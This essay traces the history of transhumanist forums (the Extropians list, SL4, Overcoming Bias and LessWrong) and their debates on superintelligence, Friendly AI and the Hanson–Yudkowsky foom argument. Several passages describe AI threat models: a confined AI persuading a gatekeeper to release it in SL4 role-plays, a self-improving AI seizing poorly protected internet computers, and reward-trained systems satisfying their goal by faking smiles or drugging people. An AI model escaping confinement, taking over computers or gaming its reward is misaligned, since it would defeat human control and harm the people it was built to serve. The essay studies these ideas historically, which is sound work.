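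The next day Bostrom (1998) considered what would happen if they got it wrong. "Then possibly we're fucked", he wrote. But he thought the risk was small and that safeguards could reduce it further, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the machine by democratic vote. This clause seems to need the definition Yudkowsky had asked for, since the machine must know who gets a vote. Bostrom could have answered that a superintelligence would understand what people had meant by their moral terms, since he thought the hard part was to make it want to follow them.

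Yudkowsky and Bostrom also disagreed about what was worth saving. Yudkowsky thought it would be immoral to make sure in advance that superintelligences were kind to humans. Bostrom answered that even if favouring human survival were slightly immoral, people should do it anyway, because they want to survive. He suggested that he and Yudkowsky agree to disagree on this.

In February 1999, Yudkowsky made a new argument that did not depend on morality being objective. He claimed that he could write an AI with no initial goals, and that superintelligences probably would not have goals in the human sense. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour simply is smart, purposeful action. If so, a machine with no goals would have no reason to do anything, even look for correct answers.

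A month later, in a thread called "Yudkowsky's AI (again)", Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at 30 per cent at most. Den Otter (1999), who quotes the estimate, suggested escaping in a spacecraft. Yudkowsky mainly feared a war fought with nanotechnology, which he expected before 2015. He saw a self-improving AI as the way to save humanity, but realistically expected one only in 2020. This explains why he had so little patience with Bostrom's advice to take as many precautions as time allowed.

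Another subscriber, Billy Brown, saw little danger in the singularity, because he thought such a powerful machine would hardly care about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked, "Why not?" He argued that if the machine gained even slightly from using people's atoms, everyone could die, unless its makers had taken care to make it ethical.

Nobody visibly changed his mind in these exchanges. Yudkowsky's 2001 treatise on Friendly AI is much closer to what Bostrom had proposed, but the threads do not show that Bostrom persuaded him. The two men's main objections are compatible. If intelligence does not bring good motives, and programmers are likely to botch any motives they build in, then superintelligence is very dangerous. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky took almost exactly that position in a recent debate and also used the point about atoms.

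Shortly after the thread about his AI, Yudkowsky announced his Singularitarians list, whose members he would screen. In *Singularitarians policy*, Yudkowsky (1999) offered the Extropians a weekly summary, perhaps with names and any proprietary ideas removed.

### The Extro conferences

The Extropy Institute also held five conferences where subscribers could meet. All five covered machine intelligence, according to the programmes in the institute's *Conferences & Summits*.

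| Year and place | Keynote speaker | Session on machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1994, Sunnyvale | Hans Moravec | Keynote on the age of robots |
| 1995, Santa Monica | Marvin Minsky | Keynote on Freud as an AI theorist |
| 1997, San Jose | Eric Drexler | Panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or suddenly |
| 1999, Berkeley | Max More | Panel on whether superintelligences would converge or diverge |
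| 2001, San Jose | Ray Kurzweil | The 1999 panel's topic again, and a panel on ensuring friendly superintelligence |

Moravec's keynote had the same title as the chapter he had sent to the list nine months earlier. At the 1997 panel Hanson, who was still unknown as an economist, sat beside Minsky. By 2001 Yudkowsky was on the panel about friendly superintelligence, and his institute was a sponsor of the conference. These were useful introductions for a group whose members held few academic posts.

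The Extropians' 1999 conference was mainly about biotechnology, and the organisers of their 2001 conference wanted to confront opponents of technology. They conceded that AI has dangers, but described the opponents' "messages of doom" as "ranging from innocently mistaken to ethically abhorrent". Their targets included Bill Joy, who had warned about extinction the year before. A member could raise the dangers of AI as a design problem and get a panel, but an outsider who proposed holding the research back was more likely to be treated as an enemy.

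### Memoirs and the archive

Participants remember the list as a source of great ideas. In the Roots of Progress newsletter, Max More writes that subscribers were discussing many of today's "advanced and prophetic" ideas in the early 1990s. He also credits Finney and other Extropians with creating Bitcoin, although nobody has established who did. In *The Future Is Extropian*, a former administrator of the list calls it a "distributed research environment" and traces Bitcoin, AI research and the study of existential risk back to it. He presents his current work as a continuation of the same tradition.

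The archive supports part of this. It contains early messages such as McCluskey's worry about AI in 1993 and Bostrom's remark about atoms in 1999. But people who look back tend to pick out the messages that turned out to matter and leave out the rest, such as those about soya.

Much less survives from before 1996 to check participants' recollections against. Finney said in 2006, as quoted by CryptoCoinsNews, that many participants remembered the lost early discussion as among the most engaging they had known, while May remembered flame wars. Both accounts could be right, since the list was busy enough to include both kinds of exchange.

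The former administrator also praises the subscribers for combining direct criticism with good faith, and for their willingness to revise their ideas. The exchanges between Bostrom and Yudkowsky fit the description of direct criticism in good faith very well. They were blunt and friendly, and Bostrom joked about one day making Yudkowsky's list of "semi-sane persons". Willingness to revise is harder to find there, since neither man told the list that winter that he was revising his ideas.

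## SL4 as a specialised list on machine intelligence

Yudkowsky's Singularitarians list, started in April 1999, grew out of three complaints about the Extropians list: subscribers said too little about what to do now, nobody talking there had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor. In his charter, he hoped to attract internet tycoons, science fiction authors and AI researchers. Admission would depend on supply and demand. Singularitarians had many intelligent people but little money, so he would admit "any random millionaire" who thought he might be interested, while enthusiasts with nothing scarce to offer would have to meet the strictest standards of reasoning and manners.

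He also limited debate. Most posts were supposed to be announcements. If a member posted an opinion, someone could respond and the author could answer, but anyone who wanted to continue had to move to the Extropians list or wait a week and write a counter-article of equal quality.

SL4 was using the same hosting service, OneList, when Greg A wrote to it in March 2000. But SL4 was a discussion list, and its subscribers argued at length about ethics, which the 1999 charter had excluded. Excluding ethics made little sense once the practical work was to design a machine's goals.

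Yudkowsky had also become less keen on screening people, at least on Extropians. In November 2000 he objected to that list's approval procedure and wanted moderators who were "less reluctant to exercise the power that they have", or better filtering software. On SL4 he relied on moderation and on what he expected newcomers to know already.

### The scale of future shock

The list's name stands for "shock level four", a level on the scale of future shock that Yudkowsky published in 1999. He borrowed the phrase "future shock" from Alvin Toffler's 1970 book about people overwhelmed by rapid change. A person's level on the scale depends on which technologies they can contemplate calmly.

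| Level | Examples of what a person can take calmly | Typical people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technology in everyday use | The general public |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Programmers and early adopters |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets | Science fiction fans |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, copying a mind into a computer | Extropians and other transhumanists |
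| 4 | The singularity, minds far beyond the human | Singularitarians |

The scale was at first a guide to persuasion. In a website notice titled *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, the Foresight Institute called it a tool of "memetic engineering", meaning the deliberate spreading of ideas, and suggested that careful wording could move people up the scale. According to the notice, readers had probably found their own level if lower levels seemed boring and higher ones seemed flaky. The institute said it was not endorsing any level as correct.

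Discussion on SL4 started from level four. Subscribers wanted to discuss what a machine with greater-than-human intelligence would do and how to build it safely, rather than whether machines could ever think or whether such intelligence was possible.

The scale doesn't require any particular belief, since a person could contemplate superintelligence calmly and still think it was five hundred years away. But such a person would have had little to do on a list where members were supposed to have settled that question, so in practice the test of composure worked as a test of belief.

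In October 2000 Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone was using the shock level scale to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them. He joked that by his definition New Agers were at about level minus three, since pyramids could still impress them. A name like SL4 could therefore attract people who found superintelligence thrilling rather than people who were no longer shocked by it.

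A later LessWrong post, *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, makes a more basic criticism. It argues that the levels form a ladder only if each futurist imagines a single future with more or less technology. Someone who considered many possible futures would give each technology its own probability. An ignorant futurist would then underrate many possible technologies and overrate many impossible ones, so the levels would not simply rank futurists by knowledge. The post makes an exception for level four because it concerns the consequences of one powerful technology, superhuman intelligence. This exception helps justify SL4's focus, since a list can reasonably take one technology as its premise, but it does not support the idea that people who reject the premise are less advanced.

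### Moderation, chat and required reading

Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list. He said members usually discussed advanced topics instead of going over the basics again. He was announcing the list's first live chat, on a server the Extropy Institute had lent, and did not yet know whether real-time conversation would need the same moderation as email.

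SL4 also had a chat room, which the chat page on its website described as "sometimes newbie-friendly", unlike the mailing list. The page said that a dozen or more people were always there, but warned newcomers that whoever answered their questions might have wandered in from another room and think "the Singularity is a kind of fish". Many of the same people also used the Extropians' room and one about immortality, so the specialists stayed in contact with other transhumanists. The page referred readers to the list's wiki for details of scheduled chats.

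People learned the basics from long documents on the web. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky set out the technologies and resources he thought the singularity would require, and proposed an institution to pursue it. He kept revising the text, and once SIAI existed he added a warning that much of it was obsolete, so newcomers who had already read it might have learned a plan he had since dropped.

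The main text was Yudkowsky's 2001 treatise, *Creating Friendly AI*. When he released a draft for comment that April, he asked readers to check its list of frequently asked questions before sending him theirs, since he had already heard quite a few. This helped him avoid answering the same objections repeatedly, but it also meant that critics had a lot to read first. In the typeset edition, the glossary alone takes up 46 pages, and the references begin on page 278.

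The glossary was necessary partly because Yudkowsky had coined his own terms. He wrote "supergoal" where philosophers would say "final goal", and he cited little existing literature. AI researchers outside the list could not easily tell which of his ideas were new. Subscribers who had learned the vocabulary could write to one another more briefly, but fewer people could understand their messages.

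### Bill Hibbard's proposal

The list's long dispute with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, shows how its members argued with someone who accepted most of their premises. Hibbard expected superintelligent machines and thought they could be dangerous. In 2001 he had proposed a way to make them safe. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build this recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Those machines would learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever earned a reward, and the reward would come from making people happy.

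In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed that a machine should treat its programmers' description of its goal as evidence of what they had meant. If the description contained a mistake, the machine would then have a reason to help correct it, unlike a machine that simply valued a reward signal.

In May 2003 Hibbard posted a critique of SIAI's guidelines to SL4 and to a list about artificial general intelligence. He records on his web page *SIAI critique* that one defender said the guidelines were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from other values. Bostrom had made a similar point on Extropians in 1999, when he argued that a machine with no goals would have no reason to act. This is a good objection to a machine that starts with no values, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's design, which starts with roughly the value of finding out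 what the programmers meant and acting on it. The hard part is specifying that value correctly, and Hibbard could fairly complain that nobody had done so.

Hibbard's other main objection was that safe AI would need public regulation, and that SIAI had made a fundamental error by leaving politics out. Yudkowsky's (2003) reply quotes the passage of the treatise that Hibbard attacked, an unflattering prediction of what Congress would do to regulations if it took up the subject. SIAI asked Hibbard to draft a regulation that a government could enforce, and he supplied one, along with a clarification. But he came away convinced that his opponents despised the democratic process because they despised the public, and he compared them to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s.

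Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and former chief technology officer of Webmind, thought the two sides' real disagreement was about speed. Hibbard (2003) quotes him as saying that some subscribers thought a "hard takeoff" was reasonably likely, with one system improving itself very quickly after a radical insight into AI design, while others expected a "soft takeoff", with people approaching true AI gradually.

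Goertzel's diagnosis explains much of the political quarrel. If AI arrives gradually, a government can inspect early systems, learn from accidents and change the rules. If it arrives in a sudden leap, the outcome depends on the goals of the first system, and a legislature would probably act too late. But the diagnosis doesn't settle which goals to give the machine. A poor goal is dangerous at either speed, although people have more time to notice it if progress is slow.

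### Smiles and superintelligence

The dispute about goals resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that quoted and criticised Hibbard's proposal. Yudkowsky (2006) told SL4 that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but that Hibbard had published his.

Yudkowsky's argument in the chapter starts from how a machine learns a category. Suppose engineers train a program on pictures of smiling people labelled as happy. The program finds some rule that fits the pictures, but a tiny molecular smiley face might fit the same rule, and would be much easier to make than a happy person. While the machine is weak, it can earn its reward only by pleasing people, so its behaviour looks fine, but a superintelligence could fill the galaxy with smiley faces instead.

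Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, which would not mistake a molecule for a happy person. He thought Yudkowsky was criticising a bad implementation of his idea. Yudkowsky answered that the problem was general to this kind of learning, and that one can always appeal to a different algorithm that avoids it in some unspecified way. Hibbard (2006) thought Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem.

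Robin Lee Powell, another subscriber, took up the argument, and he and Hibbard exchanged seven messages in about 26 hours. Hibbard challenged him to argue against a better version of the proposal. In this version, the machine would recognise human emotions as accurately as any person does and count the dead as maximally unhappy, so it could not improve its score by killing miserable people.

The second condition is a clever repair, but it also suggests what is wrong with the approach. Hibbard had noticed one way a machine could satisfy the goal and still horrify its makers, and had added a clause to block it. He would have needed a clause for every such way, including those that only a superintelligence would think of. Better recognition of happiness doesn't help much, because a machine that drugged everyone into permanent bliss could accurately report that they were happy.

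Yudkowsky therefore had the stronger position on goals, though his smiley faces were a poor example because one could reply that a better recogniser would solve the problem. He also relied on examples to argue against this kind of learning in general, and Hibbard was right to ask for more than examples. Hibbard's position on regulation did not depend on his reward scheme, so the scheme's failure would not have shown that governments should stay out.

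### What specialisation gained and lost

SL4 gave its members a common starting point, which allowed some very elaborate arguments. Rolf Nelson proposed on the list a way to deter a hostile AI. People could commit now to running many simulations of hostile AIs if they ever built a friendly AI, and to rewarding the simulated AIs that spared humanity. A real hostile AI, unable to tell whether it was in a simulation, might then spare humanity too. To take this seriously, a reader must already accept superintelligence, convincing simulations and a particular view of how to reason about one's own situation. Members of a general list would probably have kept debating superintelligence itself. SL4 subscribers also staged role-plays in which one person, playing a confined AI, tried to persuade another to let it out.

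The list had critics. Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years, but he never accepted Yudkowsky's view of the danger. In October 2000 Yudkowsky reported that the two had been trading comments on SL4, and that Goertzel imagined a friendly AI growing slowly more intelligent within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to change his mind, or at least to persuade him that it made sense to overdesign for a fast takeoff, which even someone who thought one unlikely could accept.

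In an essay in the online journal *DynaPsych*, Goertzel (2004) compared an AI that would improve itself guided by a principle of "Voluntary Joyous Growth" with an AI dictator that would keep the peace and stop people from building anything more advanced. He tentatively preferred the first, but thought that people needed to experiment with primitive AIs before they could understand the risks of either. Yudkowsky feared that the first powerful system might also be the last, in which case such experiments could come too late or go badly wrong.

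Goertzel later wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. By then he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, but he still thought readers had to construct a clear argument for the institute's central fear themselves. In his version, someone builds an advanced AI without a provably friendly design. The AI would probably improve itself very fast and would probably end up as one of the many kinds of mind that do not fit fragile human values well enough to keep people around. Goertzel thought this reasoning made sense given its premises, but he rejected the premises.

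This testimony is damaging to the required reading, because if a friendly expert who had followed the discussion for years could not find the argument there, a sceptical professor was unlikely to. Philosophers and computer scientists were publishing on machine ethics in the same years, but they and SL4's members took little notice of each other. SL4's rules were not solely to blame, since the academics could have joined. But Hibbard and Goertzel both expected superintelligent machines, so their presence does not show that members would have listened to someone who doubted the whole premise.

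### How the list declined

SL4 emptied while interest in its subject was growing. Many subscribers followed Yudkowsky to Overcoming Bias and then to LessWrong. Wei Dai, a programmer who ran his own mailing list and had debated Yudkowsky on SL4, told his subscribers in *everything-list and the Singularity* that he now spent most of his online discussion time at LessWrong.

Blogs were also easier to read. Following a mailing list usually meant subscribing and dealing with the email. One SL4 subscriber did not mind this, but he expected that many of the readers he wanted would, so he posted his comments on Overcoming Bias instead.

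Another subscriber complained of repetition, a lack of links between messages and too little moderation. This is surprising, because the list's founder had wanted firm moderators and had written long documents to stop people going over the basics. Moderators can end a bad thread, but good messages on a mailing list get buried as quickly as bad ones, so newcomers raise the same points again. The subscriber suggested collecting the list's best messages by topic, which nobody had done.

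In March 2011 he proposed formally closing SL4. Few people responded, and their views were mixed. He then compared its traffic with that of other sites and found that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active. He waited a month for further discussion, but had received only spam since his last message, so he unsubscribed.

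## Overcoming Bias as a meeting place for economists, philosophers and amateurs

When Overcoming Bias opened on 20 November 2006, its writers already knew one another. A blogger's notice from that week, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases*, lists Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney, Peter McCluskey and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all of whom had written to the Extropians list in the 1990s. The blogger called them "a group of philosophers", though only Bostrom did philosophy for a living. Hanson was an economist and Finney a programmer. In *New blog*, McCluskey (2006) told readers of his own site that he would post at Overcoming Bias between once a month and once a week. He described himself there as a "somewhat libertarian stock market speculator".

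Oxford's name probably led some readers to mistake the blog's amateurs for academics. The launch post described the blog as "brought to you by" the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, and Yudkowsky published there alongside Oxford philosophers. A casual reader could not tell which of the writers held academic posts.

Anyone could comment on most posts, but to write one, an outsider had to email Hanson a link to a thoughtful essay on bias, which could have appeared anywhere. This was stricter than the rule for joining a mailing list, though it did not require a degree. The note *Contributors: Be Half Accessible* explains that the organisers wanted a cross between a group blog and a conversation among experts. It asks contributors to write half their posts for a wide audience, because most readers would leave if they mainly saw formal discussions of probability and knowledge.

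### Who did the writing

When the blog was 50 days old, Hanson credited 90 of its 101 posts to thirteen people, nearly all of whom fit into three rough groups.

| Group | Posts in the first 50 days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | Robin Hanson 45, David Balan 7, Arnold Kling 1, Adrian Tschoegl 1 | 54 |
| Oxford philosophers | Nicholas Shackel 3, Nick Bostrom 2, Guy Kahane 2 | 7 |
| Writers without academic posts | Hal Finney 16, Eliezer Yudkowsky 7, Peter McCluskey 3, Chris Hibbert 1, Carl Shulman 1 | 28 |

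A contributor named Weeden wrote the remaining post. Hanson wrote most of the economists' posts himself. The Oxford philosophers, whose institute sponsored the blog, together wrote fewer than half as many posts as Finney.

By Price's square-root rule, three or four of the thirteen authors should have written about half the posts. On Overcoming Bias the top four wrote 75 of the 90 posts, or 83 per cent, so the writing was far more concentrated than in the fields Price studied. Anyone who relied on the blog's own list of contributors would overestimate how many people were writing. An early version, which the *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces, has 21 names, including Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, two economists who studied prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

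Yudkowsky began posting daily in August 2007. In *Misc Meta* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he put his output for November alone at 40,965 words. He also listed the eight people who had by then written ten or more posts: himself, Hanson, Finney, Bostrom, Balan, Stuart Armstrong, the economist James Miller and the statistician Andrew Gelman.

In *Overcoming Bias After One Year*, Hanson (2007) reported that the blog had received half a million visits and more than 12,000 comments. But he found blogging "less of a conversation than I'd hoped, even among blog coauthors", and was not sure anyone would build on his ideas. He cut his own posts from six a week to three. His figures partly support him. The blog averaged about twice as many visits a day over the whole year as in its first 50 days, but comments rose only from about 28 a day to 33, so most of the new visitors apparently came to read.

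### Why disagreement was a common subject

These writers shared an interest in how people make mistakes. Hanson wrote about voters' mistakes in economics, Kahane asked whether self-deception makes people happier, and Finney reported research on which kinds of expert make good forecasts. AI did not bring them together on the blog. LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* lists the first 48 posts by title, and none is plainly about AI.

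The contributors also answered one another. On 25 November Bostrom, a philosopher, defined a bias as a non-rational factor that systematically pushes beliefs in one direction. The next day Hanson, an economist, suggested "cheaply avoidable error" instead, and Yudkowsky, an amateur, argued that it was better to start from the patterns of error people show than from a definition.

Nineteen of the first 101 posts were about disagreement, more than any other topic. Much of this interest came from a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. It applies to two rational people with the same prior, meaning they would assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Aumann proved that if their estimates of how likely something is are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence and never share it. Common knowledge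 means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether a bag contains two red balls and one blue, or one red and two blue. Ruth draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and gets red both times. The odds that the bag is mostly red are now four to one, or 80 per cent. Sam draws one blue ball and puts the probability at 33 per cent. They tell each other only these two numbers. Sam can work out that Ruth has seen two more reds than blues, and Ruth can work out that Sam has seen one more blue than red. Together they have seen one more red than blue, which makes the odds two to one, so both move to 67 per cent. This is higher than the average of their two numbers, 57 per cent, because Ruth had the stronger evidence.

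People who exchange opinions seldom end up like Ruth and Sam. If the theorem's assumptions hold, at least one person in each lasting disagreement is irrational, and Hanson treated this as a reason to work on bias before anything else. Econlib, an economics website, summarises a talk in which he argued that anyone with a cause faces disagreement, if only about how much the cause matters, and that the people who disagree are usually more right than that person thinks. He concluded that people should try to become less biased before they commit to a cause. The argument also applies to Hanson's own cause, since most people would not rank overcoming bias first. He could reply that someone who works on bias has a better chance than most of noticing such a mistake.

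Other contributors were less sure that disagreement is irrational. Shackel argued in December 2006 that some disagreements are reasonable because people can have evidence or insights that they cannot communicate. Thirty years of experience, for example, may not be as easy to convey in a number as Ruth's two red balls. Collins had said something similar about tacit knowledge among scientists.

The assumption of a common prior is also doubtful. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström (2013) pointed out that nobody can say what the objectively correct prior is. He therefore saw no compelling reason to call at least one of two people irrational just because they started from different priors. One of Hanson's first posts, about beliefs that run in families, suggests a partial answer. If you would hold the opposite opinion with different genes, you have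 some reason to trust your opinion less. But this is only a reason to doubt your prior, and you would still need to know which one to adopt.

### The debate about foom

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long public argument about whether one AI system could improve itself fast enough to outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the argument, and its main parts contain 55 posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote all but three of them, in nearly equal numbers. Shulman wrote two, Miller wrote one, and the Oxford philosophers wrote none.

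Both men thought it fairly likely that computers would transform society within about a century. Hanson expected people to learn to copy human brains into software. Employers could then duplicate workers cheaply, and the whole economy would change very quickly. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that an AI would redesign itself, perhaps in weeks or even hours, until it could take over the world.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose staff use their tools to make better tools, then use those to make even better ones. They keep the main improvements to themselves until their costs are low enough for them to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

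The next day Hanson described a real case. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had seen what computers could do long before most people, and he had a skilled team, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to take over the world if UberTool was implausible.

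Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's process did not feed back on itself strongly enough. Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be improving the system that made the improvements.

Häggström tested this answer with round numbers. If writing takes up 2 per cent of research time, even a word processor that made writing instantaneous could save only that 2 per cent. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of the work goes on inside the AI. If that part became instantaneous, research would go ten times as fast, but it could speed up further only if the AI found ways to shorten the remaining tenth. Häggström thought it might, but he asked why the same argument wouldn't apply to word processors, and he was not sure that Yudkowsky had dealt with this. One could answer that an intelligent machine, unlike a word processor, can think about laboratory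 logistics. That is a reason to treat the cases differently, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining tenth the machine could remove.

### Growth rates and optimisation

Hanson preferred to reason from past growth. He thought the world economy, broadly defined, had grown at a mostly constant exponential rate for a few million years, except for sudden accelerations that came with the modern human brain, farming and industry. He used the size and timing of these accelerations to predict another, which he expected to come from copied minds.

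He also thought that winners' leads over their competitors had been shrinking. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much smaller gaps between competitors. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. If the trend continued, the next great innovation would also spread.

Yudkowsky did not accept farming and industry as comparable cases. He recognised two successful takeovers of the world, by the first life and by the human brain, and both ended with one clear winner. Much of the argument therefore depended on which past events to count, and there were very few to choose from. Häggström thought Hanson had too little data to support a prediction, especially without a mechanism to make the pattern continue.

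Yudkowsky wanted to start from mechanisms. He described evolution and human thought as two kinds of optimisation, or searches for the few designs that work among the many that don't. Evolution slowly produced brains, and brains then produced tools and science much faster, but no brain could rewrite its own basic design. An AI could, so each improvement might help it find the next. In one post he imagined two observers who had never seen an intelligent being, arguing about what the first humans might achieve. An observer who trusted past trends would badly underestimate them. Häggström liked the dialogue but had a nagging feeling that it resembled a favourite argument of cranks, who remind their critics that people laughed at Galileo too.

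Yudkowsky had abandoned a much simpler argument that he made in 1996, as a teenager. He had started from the rule that computer speeds double every two years. If AIs did the research, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year because the researchers were twice as fast, and the next six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so the speed would grow without limit within four years. By 2008 he thought it naive to extend the hardware trend indefinitely, and he expected more of the progress to come from better software. He also thought an AI would not have to invent faster chips straight away, since it could take over badly protected computers on the internet.

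### What they conceded and what remained

Hanson's fourth post listed factors that affect how far the winner of a competition pulls ahead. The gap is likely to be larger if one win makes the next easier or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if competitors can copy one another or need one another's products. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and suggested more, many of which Hanson added. He also objected that Hanson was using "unfriendly" to mean dominant, while Yudkowsky used it for a machine with harmful goals. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence.

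But Hanson did not see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools, and he was not sure he understood the factor that Yudkowsky called "recursivity". By this point the disagreement was fairly precise, though nobody in 2008 had the evidence to settle it. Whoever first finds the key ideas could get far ahead if intelligence depends on a few deep ones, but if it depends on thousands of small ones, no team is likely to find most of them alone, and each can copy the rest from others.

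Both men knew Aumann's theorem, which made their failure to agree rather embarrassing. Häggström thought Yudkowsky in particular was obsessed with it. Several of the later posts, including *True Sources of Disagreement* and *The Mechanics of Disagreement*, are about why they disagreed. The theorem gave them a reason to keep looking for the source of their dispute, but no way to determine whose estimate should change.

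Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011. Yudkowsky's institute published the 730-page book two years later, and its readers were also divided. Häggström did not know who was right but found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of it. A blogger at Econlib agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would come gradually, without one dramatic winner, but was surprised that Hanson shared Yudkowsky's premise that superintelligence was plausible at all.

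Hanson kept working on his own scenario, an economy of copied minds. In 2012 he brought three co-bloggers, including Shulman, into Overcoming Bias to give himself more time to write a book about it. By 2013 he was privately circulating a draft and had asked readers including Häggström for criticism.

Yudkowsky came to think that he had been too cautious. The Alignment Forum's page on the debate lists a post he wrote in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. He has also written that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, advanced sooner and faster than his 2008 position implied. This concession is odd because it places the truth even further from Hanson's view. It also doesn't settle Hanson's main doubt, which was whether one system would leave its rivals behind, since several could improve very quickly side by side. Another AI researcher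 told Yudkowsky that he had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, and had therefore expected a sudden jump that left people little time to learn and prepare.

Yudkowsky's argument about motives, which he repeated in the debate Mindplex reported in 2026, does not depend on foom. It could hold even if Hanson was right about speed, although slower change would give people more chances to correct a machine's goals.

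### What the contributors gained

Yudkowsky gained the most readers. The whole blog had about 46,000 page views a month in its first 50 days, and once he was posting daily, he was getting around 250,000. One of his posts, on the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, reached the top of the link-sharing site Reddit. He was glad of the attention but wary of writing more political posts, because he thought they attracted worse discussion. He was also planning a meeting for readers near San Francisco.

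The academics' gains are harder to identify. Hanson got tenure before the blog started and his FHI post at about the time it started, so he owed neither to the blog. His university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, shows that he kept the post until the institute closed in 2024. The Oxford philosophers found a public audience for questions about rational belief, though they could also have discussed these questions in journals.

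Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the 2013 report that closes the debate book, is the clearest case of a blog argument turning into longer research. In his review of the book, Häggström found the report more rigorous and systematic than the posts. But Yudkowsky's own institute published it, so it did little to show that academics had accepted the subject. Häggström also wrote that mainstream discourse almost entirely ignored both Yudkowsky and Hanson.

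### The split of 2009

The blog's future was already in question during the debate. *Whither OB?* (2008) opened for discussion on 17 November, the day after Hanson posted his list of factors. One reader called the blog the "Robin and Eliezer show", with occasional guest hosts, and questioned whether it was worth rebuilding without them. That description fits the debate, in which the two men wrote 52 of the 55 posts. The lesswrong.com address dates from 10 December, when they were still arguing.

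In January 2009 Yudkowsky announced a more open sister site. Readers would write posts on LessWrong, and the editors would promote the best ones to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as LessWrong's front page. If readers did not write enough good posts, the editors could separate the sites again. When a test version opened in late February, Yudkowsky reported that he, Hanson and "Nick", presumably Bostrom, had already revised some of the plans. The sites ended up separate. Yudkowsky moved his old posts to LessWrong as starting material, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

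Some readers suspected that the new software was an excuse for a split with other causes. Hanson said that the topics had drifted, and that his colleague Tyler Cowen had warned him from the start that a blog's lead authors define it better than its topic does. The two men also seem to have wanted different things. Yudkowsky was trying to get readers to write, while Hanson had doubted since 2007 that blogging produced much conversation. One reader thought they had been better together. After the move, readers had to visit two sites to follow both men's new posts.

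## How voting, karma and the wiki shaped discussion on LessWrong

LessWrong opened to posts from its readers in March 2009. According to the announcement, *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong*, a user needed at least 20 upvotes on comments to post, though an administrator could temporarily waive the requirement. This let readers decide by voting who could post, whereas newcomers to SL4 had faced a moderator and a very long treatise.

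LessWrong ran on code adapted from Reddit, which let readers vote posts and comments up or down. Each user had a score, called karma, which rose and fell with other users' votes. Some Extropians had hoped the Hawthorne Exchange would provide a similar measure of reputation, but karma was harder to inflate because users could not trade it.

### The rules of the original site

*About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009) explained the system to newcomers. The site's administrators updated it over the years, so it also covers a discussion area they added later for topics not ready for a full post.

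| Action or event | Rule |
|---|---|
| Publishing in the main area | At least 20 karma |
| Publishing in the discussion area | At least 2 karma |
| A vote on a post in the main area | Worth 10 points, up or down |
| A vote on a discussion post or a comment | Worth 1 point, up or down |
| Casting downvotes | At most four times one's own karma |
| A comment that falls to −3 | Collapses for most readers |

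Editors chose which posts to promote to the front page, which they intended for casual or busy readers. They looked for substantive new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance. Votes could influence promotion but did not decide it, so a few editors controlled what most visitors saw first.

Suppose a new reader, Nora, earns 25 points from comments and then publishes a post in the main area arguing that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. If twelve people vote it up and two vote it down, she gains 100 points. An editor may promote the post, and the points let her keep publishing for a long time without anyone having asked about her degree or job.

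Now suppose two people vote the post up and six vote it down. Nora loses 40 points and drops to −15. The editors are unlikely to promote the post, and newer posts soon push it down the list. She must gain 17 points before she can post even in the discussion area, and 35 before she can post in the main one. If she defends herself in the comments and a reply falls to −3, most readers will no longer see it. Yudkowsky warned users against writing long, thoughtful answers to trolls, since hardly anyone would read them.

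Nora also can no longer downvote, because her allowance depends on her karma. The limit presumably stopped troublemakers from downvoting indiscriminately, but it also left people with unpopular opinions less able to vote against popular ones.

### The Sequences and the wiki

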